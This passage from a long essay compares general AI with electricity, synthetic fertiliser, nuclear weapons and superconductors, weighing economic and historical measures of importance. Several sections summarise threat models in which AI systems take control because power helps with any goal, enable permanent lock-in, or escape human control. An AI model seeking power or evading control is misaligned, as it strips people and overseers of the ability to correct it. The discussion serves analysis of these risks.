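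The history of electricity also suggests that expert help is not enough to make firms replace equipment that still works. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began lending motors to manufacturers and doing the engineering and installation for free. According to Devine, utilities had more success selling such services to firms building new factories than to firms that already generated their own power, because few manufacturers would write off working equipment. General AI might face the same resistance in steelworks and hospitals. It should face less in insurance or software, where there is little machinery to replace and a new firm could organise around AI from the start.

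General AI could shorten the part of the delay that comes from working out what to do. Engineers understood most of the advantages of unit drive by 1901, twenty years after Edison's first power stations, but it became common only in the 1920s. Some of the intervening time went on further design work, such as adapting machine tools and improving generators, which general AI could also have sped up. Much of the rest went on building power stations and waiting for old factories to wear out, and better advice would have done little to speed up either.

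## Synthetic fertiliser and nuclear weapons

Electricity and computers rank high partly because almost every industry uses them. Synthetic nitrogen fertiliser and nuclear weapons have few uses and account for very little of national income. Each still ranks near the top by some standard, because fertiliser helps to feed almost half of humanity and nuclear weapons could kill a large part of the world's population.

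### Making ammonia from air

Plants need nitrogen to make protein. Air is 78% nitrogen, but the atoms come in tightly bonded pairs that most plants cannot use. Farmers used to rely on manure, on natural deposits such as Chilean saltpetre, and on legumes such as peas and beans, which host bacteria that convert the nitrogen. The German chemist Fritz Haber found a way to make nitrogen from the air react with hydrogen over iron, at high pressure and temperature:

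N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

The Haber-Bosch process makes ammonia, which factories can turn into fertiliser or explosives. *Detonator of the population explosion* (Smil, 1999) describes how the process reached industry in just over four years. Haber demonstrated it to chemists from the company BASF in July 1909. The head of BASF's laboratories was horrified that it needed 100 atmospheres of pressure, because a vessel at only seven had just blown up. But Carl Bosch, who ran the company's nitrogen research, was sure that steelmakers could supply strong enough equipment, and BASF began commercial production in September 1913. Unlike manufacturers adopting electric motors, farmers did not have to reorganise their work to use fertiliser, but most of the growth in its use still came after 1950.

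### How many people fertiliser feeds

Smil considers ammonia synthesis the most important invention of the twentieth century, ahead of aeroplanes, nuclear energy and computers, because the world's population could not have grown so large without it. The estimate starts from protein. Crops, and animals that eat crops, supply almost nine-tenths of the protein in human food, and the rest comes from fish and grazing animals. Synthetic fertiliser provides about half of the nitrogen that the crops need. Multiplying the two shares gives a rough figure for the protein that depends on it:

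0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

Smil's own conclusion is a little lower, that almost two-fifths of the world's people would not be here without the process.

Erisman et al. (2008), in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, instead imagine the century without it. They estimate that a hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008. They also assume that without the extra nitrogen, other improvements would have raised productivity by 20% between 1950 and 2000. In a simplified version of their calculation, a hectare would then support 1.9 × 1.2, or about 2.3 people, and the share of humanity that depends on fertiliser is:

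1 − (2.28 ÷ 4.3) ≈ 0.47

The full calculation gives 44% for 2000 and 48% for 2008, or about 3.2 billion people. The result depends heavily on the assumed 20%, as the simplified version shows.

| Assumed gain from other improvements | Share of humanity that depends on fertiliser |
|---|---|
| 20% | 47% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 100% | 12% |

A gain of 100% is hard to believe, because a shortage of nitrogen almost always limits the yields of intensive farming, however good the seeds and machinery. A gain of 50% is easier to imagine. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) finds that published estimates converge on 40 to 50%, but it is difficult in all of them to separate the effect of fertiliser from that of plant breeding, irrigation and machinery, so a third to a half is a safer range.

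Many people who depend on synthetic fertiliser would also go hungry without irrigation or modern crop varieties, so the shares of humanity that depend on each can add up to more than 100%. Without fertiliser, most of the people it supports would never have been born, rather than being born and starving. The world could also manage with much less of it. In 2005 farms used about 100 million tonnes of nitrogen from the Haber–Bosch process, but people consumed only 17 million tonnes in their food. Much of the rest polluted air and water. Smil notes that rich countries could use less by producing less surplus food and eating less meat.

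Doing without synthetic fertiliser would be far harder. In western Europe in the late nineteenth century, legumes yielded less than half as much as staple cereals. Manure only returns nitrogen that is already on the farm. Today's large supply of manure exists because synthetic fertiliser grew the animals' feed. Smil concludes that no amount of recycling or legume planting could supply enough nitrogen for poor, crowded countries with little land.

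### A cheap input with no substitute

Farmers spend little on nitrogen fertiliser relative to its importance. If it costs about $1,000 per tonne of nitrogen, 100 million tonnes cost $100 billion a year, or about 0.09% of a world GDP of $110 trillion. Superconductors might save the same share of American GDP by ending losses in power lines, so under the share rule, free fertiliser and lossless power lines would be worth about the same.

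The rule gives a sensible answer for small changes in price. If fertiliser doubled in price and farmers bought the same amount, they would spend another 0.09% of GDP. The rule fails to measure what the world would lose without fertiliser, because social saving depends on the price of the next best alternative. If farmers could have bought the same nitrogen at ten times the price, the social saving would be $900 billion a year, or 0.8% of GDP. But the formula needs an old price, and there is none if the nitrogen was not available at any price.

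Chemists had other ways to extract nitrogen from the air, but Erisman et al. describe them as inefficient and energy-intensive. If industry could have expanded one of these, the Haber-Bosch process saved only the extra cost of using it instead, though synthetic nitrogen as a whole would still have been indispensable.

Valuing the lost food at current prices understates the loss. Farming makes up about 4% of world GDP, so almost half of the harvest is worth only about 2%, but losing that much would make the price of food soar, and hungry people would give up nearly everything else to buy it. Food takes a small share of the world's income because it is plentiful, and fertiliser takes a small share because it is cheap. Economists have noted the same puzzle with water, which costs far less than diamonds although nobody can live without it.

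General AI could one day present this problem too. If it became very cheap, spending on it might be a small part of GDP even though hospitals, farms and power grids depended on it. Skilled people could replace it at first, since by definition it does work they can do. They could no longer do so if AI came to do far more work than people could take over, or if people stopped learning the skills. The share rule works better for a room-temperature superconductor, because copper or a cooled superconductor can do the job in most of its known uses.

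The ammonia used to make synthetic fertiliser can also be used to make explosives, which need large amounts of nitrogen. When a blockade cut Germany off from Chilean saltpetre in the First World War, its ammonia factories kept it supplied with ammunition and probably prolonged the war. Erisman et al. link ammonia synthesis to 100 to 150 million deaths in twentieth-century conflicts. The invention surely caused fewer deaths than that, because many armies could have found other nitrogen or killed by other means. But a standard based on lives still has to include those a technology endangers.

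### Weapons that hardly affect output

The atomic bomb was an enormous project that had little effect on the economy. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes the production of its uranium as larger than any earlier industrial project, and gives the American programme's peak spending as about 0.05% of GDP. Ord's total of $1.8 billion over three years implies about 0.3%, which is still small. Nuclear weapons also produce nothing that people buy, so they count for little in either social saving or growth accounting.

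Nuclear weapons changed relations between states. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that they permanently changed how great powers decide whether to go to war, because the knowledge of how to make them cannot be lost. A country with even a small arsenal can deter a much richer one, so military power depends less on the size of the economy than it once did. Glaser (2025), in *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies*, notes that the number of nuclear weapons is rising again for the first time since the Cold War ended.

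Nate Silver places nuclear weapons at level 9 of his ten-level scale, alongside fire, the wheel, agriculture and the printing press. In a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, Silver concedes that people living under a superpower's protection may not notice the weapons in daily life. He justifies the ranking by expected value, because they were "the first invention that had the potential to destroy humanity."

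Expected value means multiplying each outcome by its probability. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a nuclear war that would kill a billion people. The expected toll is then a million deaths a year, even though in almost every year nobody would die. A full account would also subtract the deaths from any wars that fear of these weapons has prevented, but nobody knows how many wars it has prevented.

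It is less certain that nuclear war could permanently end civilisation than that it could kill a billion people. In the 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel thought it would be difficult to be more than 99% confident that humanity would recover. On that view, a one-in-ten chance of nuclear war this century would mean at least a one-in-a-thousand chance (0.1 × 0.01) of permanent collapse. That is low, but the estimate is based on a weapon that exists and wars that have nearly happened. Garfinkel thought it was harder to set such a minimum for AI.

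### Catastrophe and power

The case that general AI could endanger humanity relies more on argument than on experience. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) make this case for transformative AI, by which they mean systems that outperform people at every economically valuable task, including physical work. They see two ways such systems could end up making the world's important decisions. Companies and governments might hand over control voluntarily, because those that kept slower human decision-makers would lose to competitors. Or the systems might take control themselves, since power and resources help with almost any goal. Growiec and Prettner expect the change to be irreversible because AI's abilities would keep growing faster than people's. If the systems' goals then conflicted with human wellbeing, humanity could go extinct or be left permanently powerless.

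They also calculate how much a planner acting for all of humanity would pay to avoid this. The amount is large even when the risk is small, and if the risk cannot be removed, the planner may prefer not to build the technology at all. That preference can change if extra wealth keeps improving people's lives without limit, because the wealth from AI could then outweigh the chance of extinction. The calculation shows how much a given risk would matter but does not estimate the risk itself. Other writers, often economists, think both the fears and the hopes are greatly exaggerated.

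AI could also shift power between states. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, predicts that one country or alliance will become far stronger than all others if AI begins to speed up its own development. Each advance would make the next one faster, so a small lead would grow. Nuclear weapons are a partial counterexample, because rivals caught up. The United States lost its monopoly on them in 1949, four years after using them. A lasting lead in AI would require rivals to fall further behind over time.

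A room-temperature superconductor ranks far lower by these standards. It might make naval motors lighter and military sensors better, but these would be improvements to existing equipment that rivals could also adopt. None of its known uses offers a plausible way to wipe out humanity or give one government permanent control.

### Importance without leverage

A technology can transform the world without giving the people who work on it early much control over the result. Garfinkel made this point in the same 2018 talk to effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them reasoned that the long-run future matters most, that technology will change it greatly, and that AI will probably change it more than most technologies. They concluded that working on AI was a good way to influence the future. Garfinkel largely accepted the premises but denied that the conclusion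 followed.

It is hard to think of anything early workers on electricity, the steam engine or steel could have done that would foreseeably have made the world better today. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well for people centuries later might have had no useful options. In Garfinkel's term, he lacked leverage, which requires an outcome that could go either way, that will last, and that people can judge to be good or bad in advance.

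Early choices can also last without mattering much. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878 and still standard. Haber's invention was far more important, but his own choices may not have mattered much more. He correctly predicted that demand for nitrogen would grow from a few hundred thousand tonnes a year to millions, but he could not foresee the pollution, and other chemists were also working on nitrogen fixation. The discoverer of a room-temperature superconductor would probably be in a similar position, able to make the material available some years earlier but not to decide how it affected the world.

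### Whether early decisions about nuclear weapons lasted

Nuclear weapons are the best historical candidate for an exception to Garfinkel's argument. The people who developed them knew how important the weapons would be, and a full-scale nuclear war could have permanent consequences. Even so, those who tried to influence the outcome had mixed success.

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and saw its military uses at once. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of research by Katja Grace, credits him with persuading other scientists to withhold many sensitive results. This effort largely ended when Frédéric Joliot-Curie insisted on publishing, and several countries then started weapons programmes. Szilard probably slowed the German project, but it fell far behind for other reasons anyway. He and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt in 1939, but the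 committee Roosevelt set up does not seem to be why the American programme later sped up.

Szilard's secrecy could not have worked for long. According to Ord, once news of nuclear fission became public in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all realised within about a week of one another that a chain reaction might be possible. Someone was very likely to build the bomb eventually, so the world's permanent knowledge of how to make it is an effect of the technology rather than of any one person's decision.

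Politicians had a better opportunity after the war. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control nuclear technology. GovAI's *International Control of Powerful Technology* finds that such radical schemes can win broad support. But *you need to know about the baruch plan* (2026) describes how the Soviet Union objected to accepting intrusive inspections in return for a promise that the United States would disarm later. Talks continued until the first Soviet test in 1949, which effectively ended the chance of central control. A much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957. If the plan could have succeeded, decisions made over a few years shaped the next eight decades, but politicians had much less leverage than it seems if Stalin would never have accepted any version of it.

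### What the reply needs in the case of AI

Garfinkel accepted that AI differs from steam in one way. When a questioner pointed out that AI is a machine for solving problems, he agreed that people might keep handing over responsibility until they could no longer take it back. But he did not expect this soon, and argued that if it took a thousand years, people today could do little to influence it. AI progress since 2018 has weakened his case that the handover is far off, though it has not shown that the handover would be permanent.

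The reply holds only if early decisions change where AI development ends up, not just when it gets there. One commenter on the talk argued that they could, because engineers can build powerful AI in many ways, whereas a triangular wheel would never have worked. The commenter added that companies may stay with whichever design comes first, since switching is expensive. This is plausible, but competition could also push every design towards similar behaviour, as thezvi fears will happen when people have to give their AI systems more and more freedom to keep up with rivals.

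The effects must also last. Garfinkel pointed out that history has few examples of choices that persisted for many centuries, apart from those about major religions. Forethought answers that AI could remove causes of past upheaval, such as rulers dying, successors having different values, and institutions gradually changing. A dominant government could train an AI to enforce a constitution, store copies of the AI in several places, and use the original to check that later versions had not changed. Rulers who could secure ten years in power might use them to secure the next twenty, and so on.

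This mechanism depends on engineers giving an AI exactly the goals they intend, which they cannot yet do reliably. If the engineers fail badly, an AI takeover might fix the future in another way, while a slight failure might leave laws and values drifting much as they do now. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson adds that even a power that dominated the Earth would face competition from alien civilisations in about a billion years. That rules out permanent control, but a billion years is long enough for the argument to hold.

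People must also be able to tell which outcome is better. This is hard even for extinction, which looks like the easiest case. Forethought thinks another intelligent species or an alien civilisation might well take humanity's place, so preventing extinction is clearly good only if humans would not do much worse than their replacements. Choosing between two constitutions is harder still. Someone in 1780 who could have fixed the laws of England for a thousand years would probably have chosen some that almost everyone now rejects.

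Foresight is of little use without influence over decision-makers. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a report which argues that Szilard and other atomic scientists failed to affect decisions about the bomb, and that only decision-makers can reliably do so. Langosco accepts a weaker version, that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they are dealing with. Ord gives the physicist Mark Oliphant as an example of someone who did influence decisions. In 1941 the head of the American uranium committee had filed away a British report on how to build a bomb without showing it to the committee's scientists. Oliphant flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied, and took the findings directly to Ernest Lawrence, who helped him persuade Washington.

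## AI that automates research

The simplest argument for ranking general AI above every other technology is that it could help invent the others. Research is largely cognitive work, and general AI could by definition do nearly all cognitive work, so it could contribute to thousands of inventions. If it can do research, then room-temperature superconductors, fusion power and new drugs become some of its products, and its value includes theirs. Anyone who accepts this argument can rank general AI above superconductors without estimating what superconductors are worth.

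The argument depends on two doubtful assumptions: that AI should be credited with the full value of discoveries people might have made anyway, and that a shortage of thinking is the only thing holding research back.

### Good's last invention

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the best-known version of the argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind, after which people would never need to invent anything again.

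People who quote the line about the last invention often leave out its condition. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* includes the full sentence, which applies only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". An AI system that could design a fusion reactor but would not do so for people, or that took power for itself, would not deserve credit for the reactor's value. The argument for a very high ranking therefore depends on both building the machine and solving the control problem.

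Good (1962) guessed that such machines would arrive in 1978, and in 1965 he still thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000. Both dates were too early. That does not refute the argument, but the argument is incomplete. Good expected electronic components to work about a million times as fast as neurons. This would speed up design, but concrete would still take as long to set, and doctors would still have to wait to see whether a patient had recovered.

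### Hybrid corn and other methods of invention

Economists have a more modest version of the argument, which does not require a machine smarter than people. In 1957 Zvi Griliches studied the spread of hybrid corn in the United States. Breeders produced it by crossing inbred lines and then crossing the offspring, a technique called double-cross hybridisation. Griliches called the technique "the invention of a method of inventing" because it let breeders develop many varieties, each suited to a particular region, rather than one superior variety.

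The double cross dates from about 1918, but most of the work remained. Breeders had to develop good hybrids separately for each region, and some regions got them much later than others.

Cockburn, Henderson and Stern argued in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (2019) that machine learning might be another method of invention, and that its effect on research might eventually outweigh its direct effect on the economy. They compared it with optical lenses, noting that spectacles were useful in themselves but microscopes and telescopes opened up new subjects. Research tools differ in how much they change research and in how many fields they are used in.

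| Research tool | Effect on research | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| New laboratory materials in drug research | Made existing steps cheaper or better | Narrow |
| Genetically engineered mice | Allowed new kinds of experiment | Biomedical research |
| Double-cross hybridisation | Gave breeders a new approach | Corn, then other crops |
| Lenses | Revealed very small and very distant things | Several sciences |
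| Digital computing | Changed how researchers calculate and handle data | Nearly every field |

In their view, machine learning belongs near the bottom of this table, among the tools with the broadest reach. But the precedent of computing weakens the case for a permanent rise in growth. Computers changed research in almost every field and became enormously cheaper, yet American productivity grew faster for only about a decade. A method of invention may only offset the growing difficulty of making discoveries, keeping growth steady when it would otherwise have slowed.

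Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* whether generative AI also qualifies. They find that it can help with observation, for instance by filling in flaws in telescope images, and with analysis, such as measuring the sentiment of large collections of text. It can help with communication by drafting literature reviews and grant applications. It can also change how research is organised by letting researchers test a "digital twin", a detailed simulation of a machine or a patient, instead of the real one.

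Baily and colleagues show that researchers are using AI, but they have much less evidence on how many more discoveries those researchers are making. Scientists and programmers account for a far larger share of conversations with Anthropic's Claude than of employment, and about 60 public companies a quarter now mention AI in connection with research when they talk to investors. AI-related patents have risen by half, but these patents cover inventions in AI rather than inventions made with it, and most of the rise came before ChatGPT. Baily and colleagues call their evidence suggestive. They point out that earlier kinds of machine learning may be losing their effect on growth, in which case generative AI would have to match that effect just to keep growth where it is.

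### Credit for the years gained

AI might make possible a discovery that people would never have made without it, make a discovery happen sooner, or save researchers time and money as one useful tool among many. The full value of a discovery can be credited to AI only in the first case. That case is hard to believe for superconductors, since people have been finding better ones for more than a century.

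If people would have made the discovery later without AI, AI should get credit only for the years gained. Suppose AI finds a room-temperature superconductor in 2040 that people would have found in 2070, and that it saves the United States $45 billion a year, the earlier estimate of total electricity savings. AI deserves credit for thirty years of savings, or $1.35 trillion.

Economists usually discount future benefits, counting each year's benefit slightly less than the one before. If the material would remain useful indefinitely, AI's share of its total value is:

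share = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + r)^T

Here r is the discount rate and T is the number of years gained. If r is 3%, the superconductor's savings are worth $1.5 trillion in 2040, and AI's share for bringing them forward by thirty years is 59%, or about $880 billion.

| Years gained | AI's share at a 3% discount rate | AI's share at a 1% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 9% |
| 30 | 59% | 26% |
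| 100 | 95% | 63% |

AI gets nearly all the credit for a discovery that people would otherwise have made only after many centuries, almost as if they would never have made it. The discount rate also matters. People who count future generations equally with their own use a rate close to zero, so for them, making a discovery a few decades sooner adds only a tiny part of its value. Speeding up research therefore matters less for the long-run future than one might expect, unless the order or timing of discoveries changes what happens afterwards.

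Even under this stricter rule, general AI would easily outrank a single discovery of modest value. At the 3% rate, bringing four equally valuable discoveries forward by ten years each is worth slightly more than the full value of one of them. An AI system that could do research in every field would presumably speed up far more than four. General AI would therefore rank above a room-temperature superconductor even if it only sped up discoveries that were already possible without it.

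Ranking AI above electricity is much harder to defend in this way, because AI systems and almost all laboratory equipment run on electricity. If AI is credited with the full value of everything that depends on it, electricity must be credited with the full value of AI and all its discoveries, and would always rank higher. The same problem arose with fertiliser and irrigation. Being necessary for a discovery is not enough to rank one technology above another.

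### What ten times as much research would achieve

The years-gained rule values one discovery at a time. To estimate the effect on technology as a whole, economists use an idea production function, which relates progress to the amount of research:

growth rate of A = S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology and S is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps and falls below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly progress gets harder as technology advances.

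Suppose AI raises research effort to ten times what it would otherwise have been, and keeps it there. Technology grows ten times as fast at first if λ is 1. But as A rises, further progress becomes harder, and growth falls until it is back at its old rate. At that point S^λ × A^(−β) has the same value as it would have had without AI. Since S^λ is 10^λ times larger, A^β must also be 10^λ times larger, so technology ends up higher by a factor of:

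10^(λ/β)

With λ = 1 and β = 3, this is the cube root of 10, or about 2.2. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in 2020 that β is about 3 for the American economy as a whole, because research effort has grown more than twentyfold since the 1930s but productivity growth has not sped up.

The gain comes early. If technology grew by 1% a year and research effort by 3% a year before AI, the function gives this path.

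| Years after research effort rises tenfold | Yearly growth of technology | Level compared with the old path | Years ahead of the old path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.0 times | 0 |
| 10 | 3.0% | 1.5 times | 40 |
| 25 | 1.7% | 1.8 times | 58 |
| 50 | 1.2% | 2.0 times | 69 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.1 times | 75 |
| Eventually | 1.0% | 2.2 times | 77 |

In the first decade, the world makes fifty years' worth of progress. A century later, growth is almost back to normal. The lead eventually reaches 77 years, whatever the values of λ and β, because research effort growing by 3% a year would have taken that long to rise tenfold by itself.

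AI would bring progress forward by more years if human research would otherwise have grown slowly. Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* uses a deliberately unrealistic model in which everyone in the world is an inventor and the population grows by 0.7% a year, doubling every century. Progress is measured in steps up the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they use, and each step takes twice as many inventor-years as the last. Without automation, people climb one step per century. A lasting tenfold rise in the number of inventors is about 3.3 doublings, so it would eventually put civilisation 3.3 steps ahead, or about 330 years.

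These results place automated research between electricity and the Industrial Revolution. If output per hour rose in line with technology, it would increase by about 115%, compared with 10 to 35% for a typical general-purpose technology, based on Syverson's figures. But world income per person rose about tenfold between 1800 and 2000 on the standard estimates of the economic historian Angus Maddison, which show a smaller rise than the ones Muehlhauser used. With β at 3, matching even that tenfold rise would take 10³, or 1,000, times the research effort.

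The answer depends heavily on the exponents. If duplicated research cuts λ to 0.5, technology rises by a factor of only 1.5. If progress gets harder more slowly, with β at 1, it rises by a factor of 10. Growth stays permanently faster only if research effort keeps growing faster, which could happen if the extra output funded ever more AI researchers. The function also measures inventions but not their use, which can lag by decades. Electricity produced a surge in productivity about forty years after power stations appeared.

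### The limit from slow steps

Someone could run a million copies of an AI scientist without having ten times as many laboratories. Research includes steps such as growing crystals, building prototypes and waiting for patients to respond, and any of these can become a bottleneck, a step that nobody can speed up and that limits the gain from speeding up the others. The overall gain is:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of time not automated + share automated ÷ AI's speed)

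If AI takes on the tasks that fill 80% of the time in a research project, the project can speed up at most fivefold, however quickly AI does them. The other 20% takes as long as before, so a ten-year project would still take two years even if AI did its part instantly.

| Share of research time that AI takes over | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
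| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Automating the last few per cent of research work matters more than improving the quality of the AI. Going from ten times human speed to infinite speed adds little when half the work is manual, but going from 95% to 99% automation multiplies the maximum speed-up by five. If a fivefold speed-up counts as a fivefold rise in research effort, technology would eventually be 1.7 times as advanced as it would have been otherwise, still a much larger gain than that from electricity.

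The limit assumes that researchers go through the same steps in the same order. AI could get around it by choosing experiments better, so that a chemist makes ten compounds instead of a thousand, or by replacing some experiments with simulations. AI could also run many projects at once, which would produce more discoveries each year, though no single one would arrive sooner. The additional projects would need more laboratories, equipment and volunteers. Electric motors likewise helped most once manufacturers had rearranged their factories.

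How much these escapes help depends on the field. In 2016, Karnofsky saw no obvious step in AI research that would require decades of trial and error, but he could point to long delays from experiments and regulation in the life sciences, for example in growing meat from stem cells. He gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, and gave an extremely effective drug against many kinds of cancer no more than a 5% chance. He expected AI to speed up biology, so the lower figure suggests that he did not expect such a drug to follow transformative AI immediately.

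### Mathematics and the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics has the fewest slow steps, and it is where AI has produced its most impressive research. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. The proof, which he found with Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

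No person could read a proof of that length, but checking it took about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, explains that number theorists and Lean experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people then compiled the code successfully, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly this statement. Several separate programs checked the reasoning, including two that have been proven unable to accept a false argument. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports compiling all 175,187 files at the University of Waterloo and also finding no errors.

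This is a strong example of AI making a discovery happen sooner. Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, and nobody knows whether they would have needed another ten years or another hundred. Alpöge guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end, so it is not quite an example of AI doing research alone.

Understanding the proof is now the slow step. Within two days, Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to it with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but does not yet prove them in ordinary mathematical language. Mathematicians can use the result at once if they only need to know that the hypothesis is true, but those who want to apply the proof's ideas to other problems have to wait for explanations, which AI can help write.

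The proof also shows that different standards of comparison can give very different rankings. It may outrank a room-temperature superconductor as a scientific achievement, but its immediate social saving is close to zero. Mathematicians had already worked out many consequences of the hypothesis by assuming it, and no industry was waiting for confirmation.

### Research without an automatic check

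Most research has no equivalent of Lean, but a machine-learning experiment at least gives a score. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI could use such scores to invent something new. They chose a training technique that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Models that had never seen that technique tried to find their own that worked as well. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments using thousands of dollars of computing.

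That is a demanding test, because the human technique was a published success that most human projects would also fall short of. The test also used only one technique. The result is good evidence that the models could not yet replace a successful research team, but weak evidence about how they compare with an average researcher.

Epoch AI, which ran that test, has also tried to automate its own work. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye gave models regular Epoch tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results as they would grade a colleague's (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The two leading models averaged 65%. In an earlier attempt by Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, AI failed every task.

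In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including two newer ones. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged about 82%, but no model met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

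This last weakness matters little in mathematics, where Lean rejects a bad proof however highly the model rates it. In other fields it could limit the gain from automation, because if AI writes a thousand research reports and can't tell which are good, people have to read them to find out. Better judgement would therefore do more to automate research than faster writing. Scores on Epoch AI's tests have risen rapidly, which suggests that these weaknesses may not last, though a model that scores 82% can still miss the most important part of a task.

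AI is already making some research tasks faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants were randomly assigned an older or newer Claude model and given eight working hours to speed up a program for training AI models. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment compared two AI models, so it does not show how much faster people work with AI than without it. The task also had a clear measure of success, which most research lacks.

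### Superconductors found with machine learning

Materials research needs a laboratory as well as a computer. In June 2026 physicists reported that machine learning had helped them find two new superconductors, one made of yttrium, ruthenium and boron and the other of lutetium, ruthenium and boron. According to Aalto University, an algorithm of this kind can examine hundreds of millions of compounds and predict which might superconduct. Chemists have made two of the thousands of candidates it has produced so far.

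The gap between thousands and two shows that making and testing compounds is the slow step. A computer can rank a compound in a fraction of a second, but someone still has to work out how to make it, produce a pure sample and cool it for testing.

Screening also produces false leads. *Developing a Complete AI-Accelerated Workflow for Superconductor Discovery* (2025) describes a model that screens for materials with a critical temperature above 5 K. It correctly rejects 99.4% of the materials that fall short, and 86% of those it selects qualify. That is excellent for a fairly common property, but a search of 100 million compounds at the same error rate would select 600,000 by mistake, and the 100 million may include only one room-temperature superconductor, if any exists. More detailed calculations could eliminate many of the mistakes before laboratory testing.

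That model also learned from calculations instead of measurements, so it is limited by the theory behind those calculations. The theory describes ordinary superconductors well, including the high-pressure hydrides, but it does not explain the copper oxides, which hold the temperature record at normal pressure. AI trained this way could miss the most promising family of materials.

The two new materials superconduct only below 0.81 K and 0.95 K, while mercury, in which superconductivity was discovered in 1911, does so below 4.2 K. The new materials have no obvious practical use. They show that a computer search can lead to a real superconductor, but not yet to a better one. Physicists also did the supporting calculations and made and tested the samples, so AI helped with the discovery but did not make it on its own.

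Several groups now hope to go much further. Aalto University's *Researchers aim to realize room-temperature superconductors starting with €2.7M in new funding* describes SuperC 2033, an international consortium led by the Aalto physicist Päivi Törmä. Periodic Labs, which former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers started in 2025 with $300 million, wants to find superconductors that work at higher temperatures. The newsletter writer thesynthesisai reports in *The Lattice* that another start-up using AI to find materials has raised $400 million. These investments reflect investors' hopes and are not evidence that a room-temperature superconductor exists.

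Periodic Labs is building laboratories in which robots make and test the materials an AI proposes. If this works, it would speed up making and testing, which is the slow step, and give the AI measurements to learn from. Cockburn and colleagues thought in 2019 that robotics had little potential, compared with machine learning, to change how people invent things. They may prove wrong about materials research, where researchers now have many predictions but few samples.

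### A drug in its final trial

Drug research has the slowest steps. When Cockburn and colleagues wrote about Atomwise, a company that used neural networks to predict which molecules might work as drugs, no drug from such methods had reached the market. On September 9, 2026, Insilico Medicine gave rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring that it had found with AI, to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial. Phase 3 is normally the last stage of testing before a company applies for approval. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

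Insilico began the project in 2019 and says it took about 18 months to go from choosing a biological target to having a candidate drug. If regulators approve rentosertib in 2030, the whole process will have taken about eleven years, and the stage that AI sped up most will have taken less than a seventh of that time. Even if AI had found the drug in a day, patients would still have waited about nine and a half years. If finding a candidate would have taken four years without AI, then AI saved two and a half years.

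Better AI could save some of the remaining time by designing trials, recruiting patients and preparing applications. But doctors would still have to wait months to see whether patients' lungs get worse more slowly. Regulators could accept less evidence, or evidence from simulations, but people would have to decide that the risk was worth taking.

AI may help more by raising the share of drugs that succeed. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved. If AI picked candidates well enough to raise that to two in ten, the same number of trials would yield twice as many new medicines, even if each trial took as long as before.

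## AI that automates most labour

Ending all losses in American power lines would save at most about 0.09% of GDP. Pay for labour is a far larger share of the economy, averaging 65% of income in American private business since 1950, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). By the share rule, a technology that cut the cost of all this work by 10% would save 6.5% of income, about 70 times as much as lossless wires.

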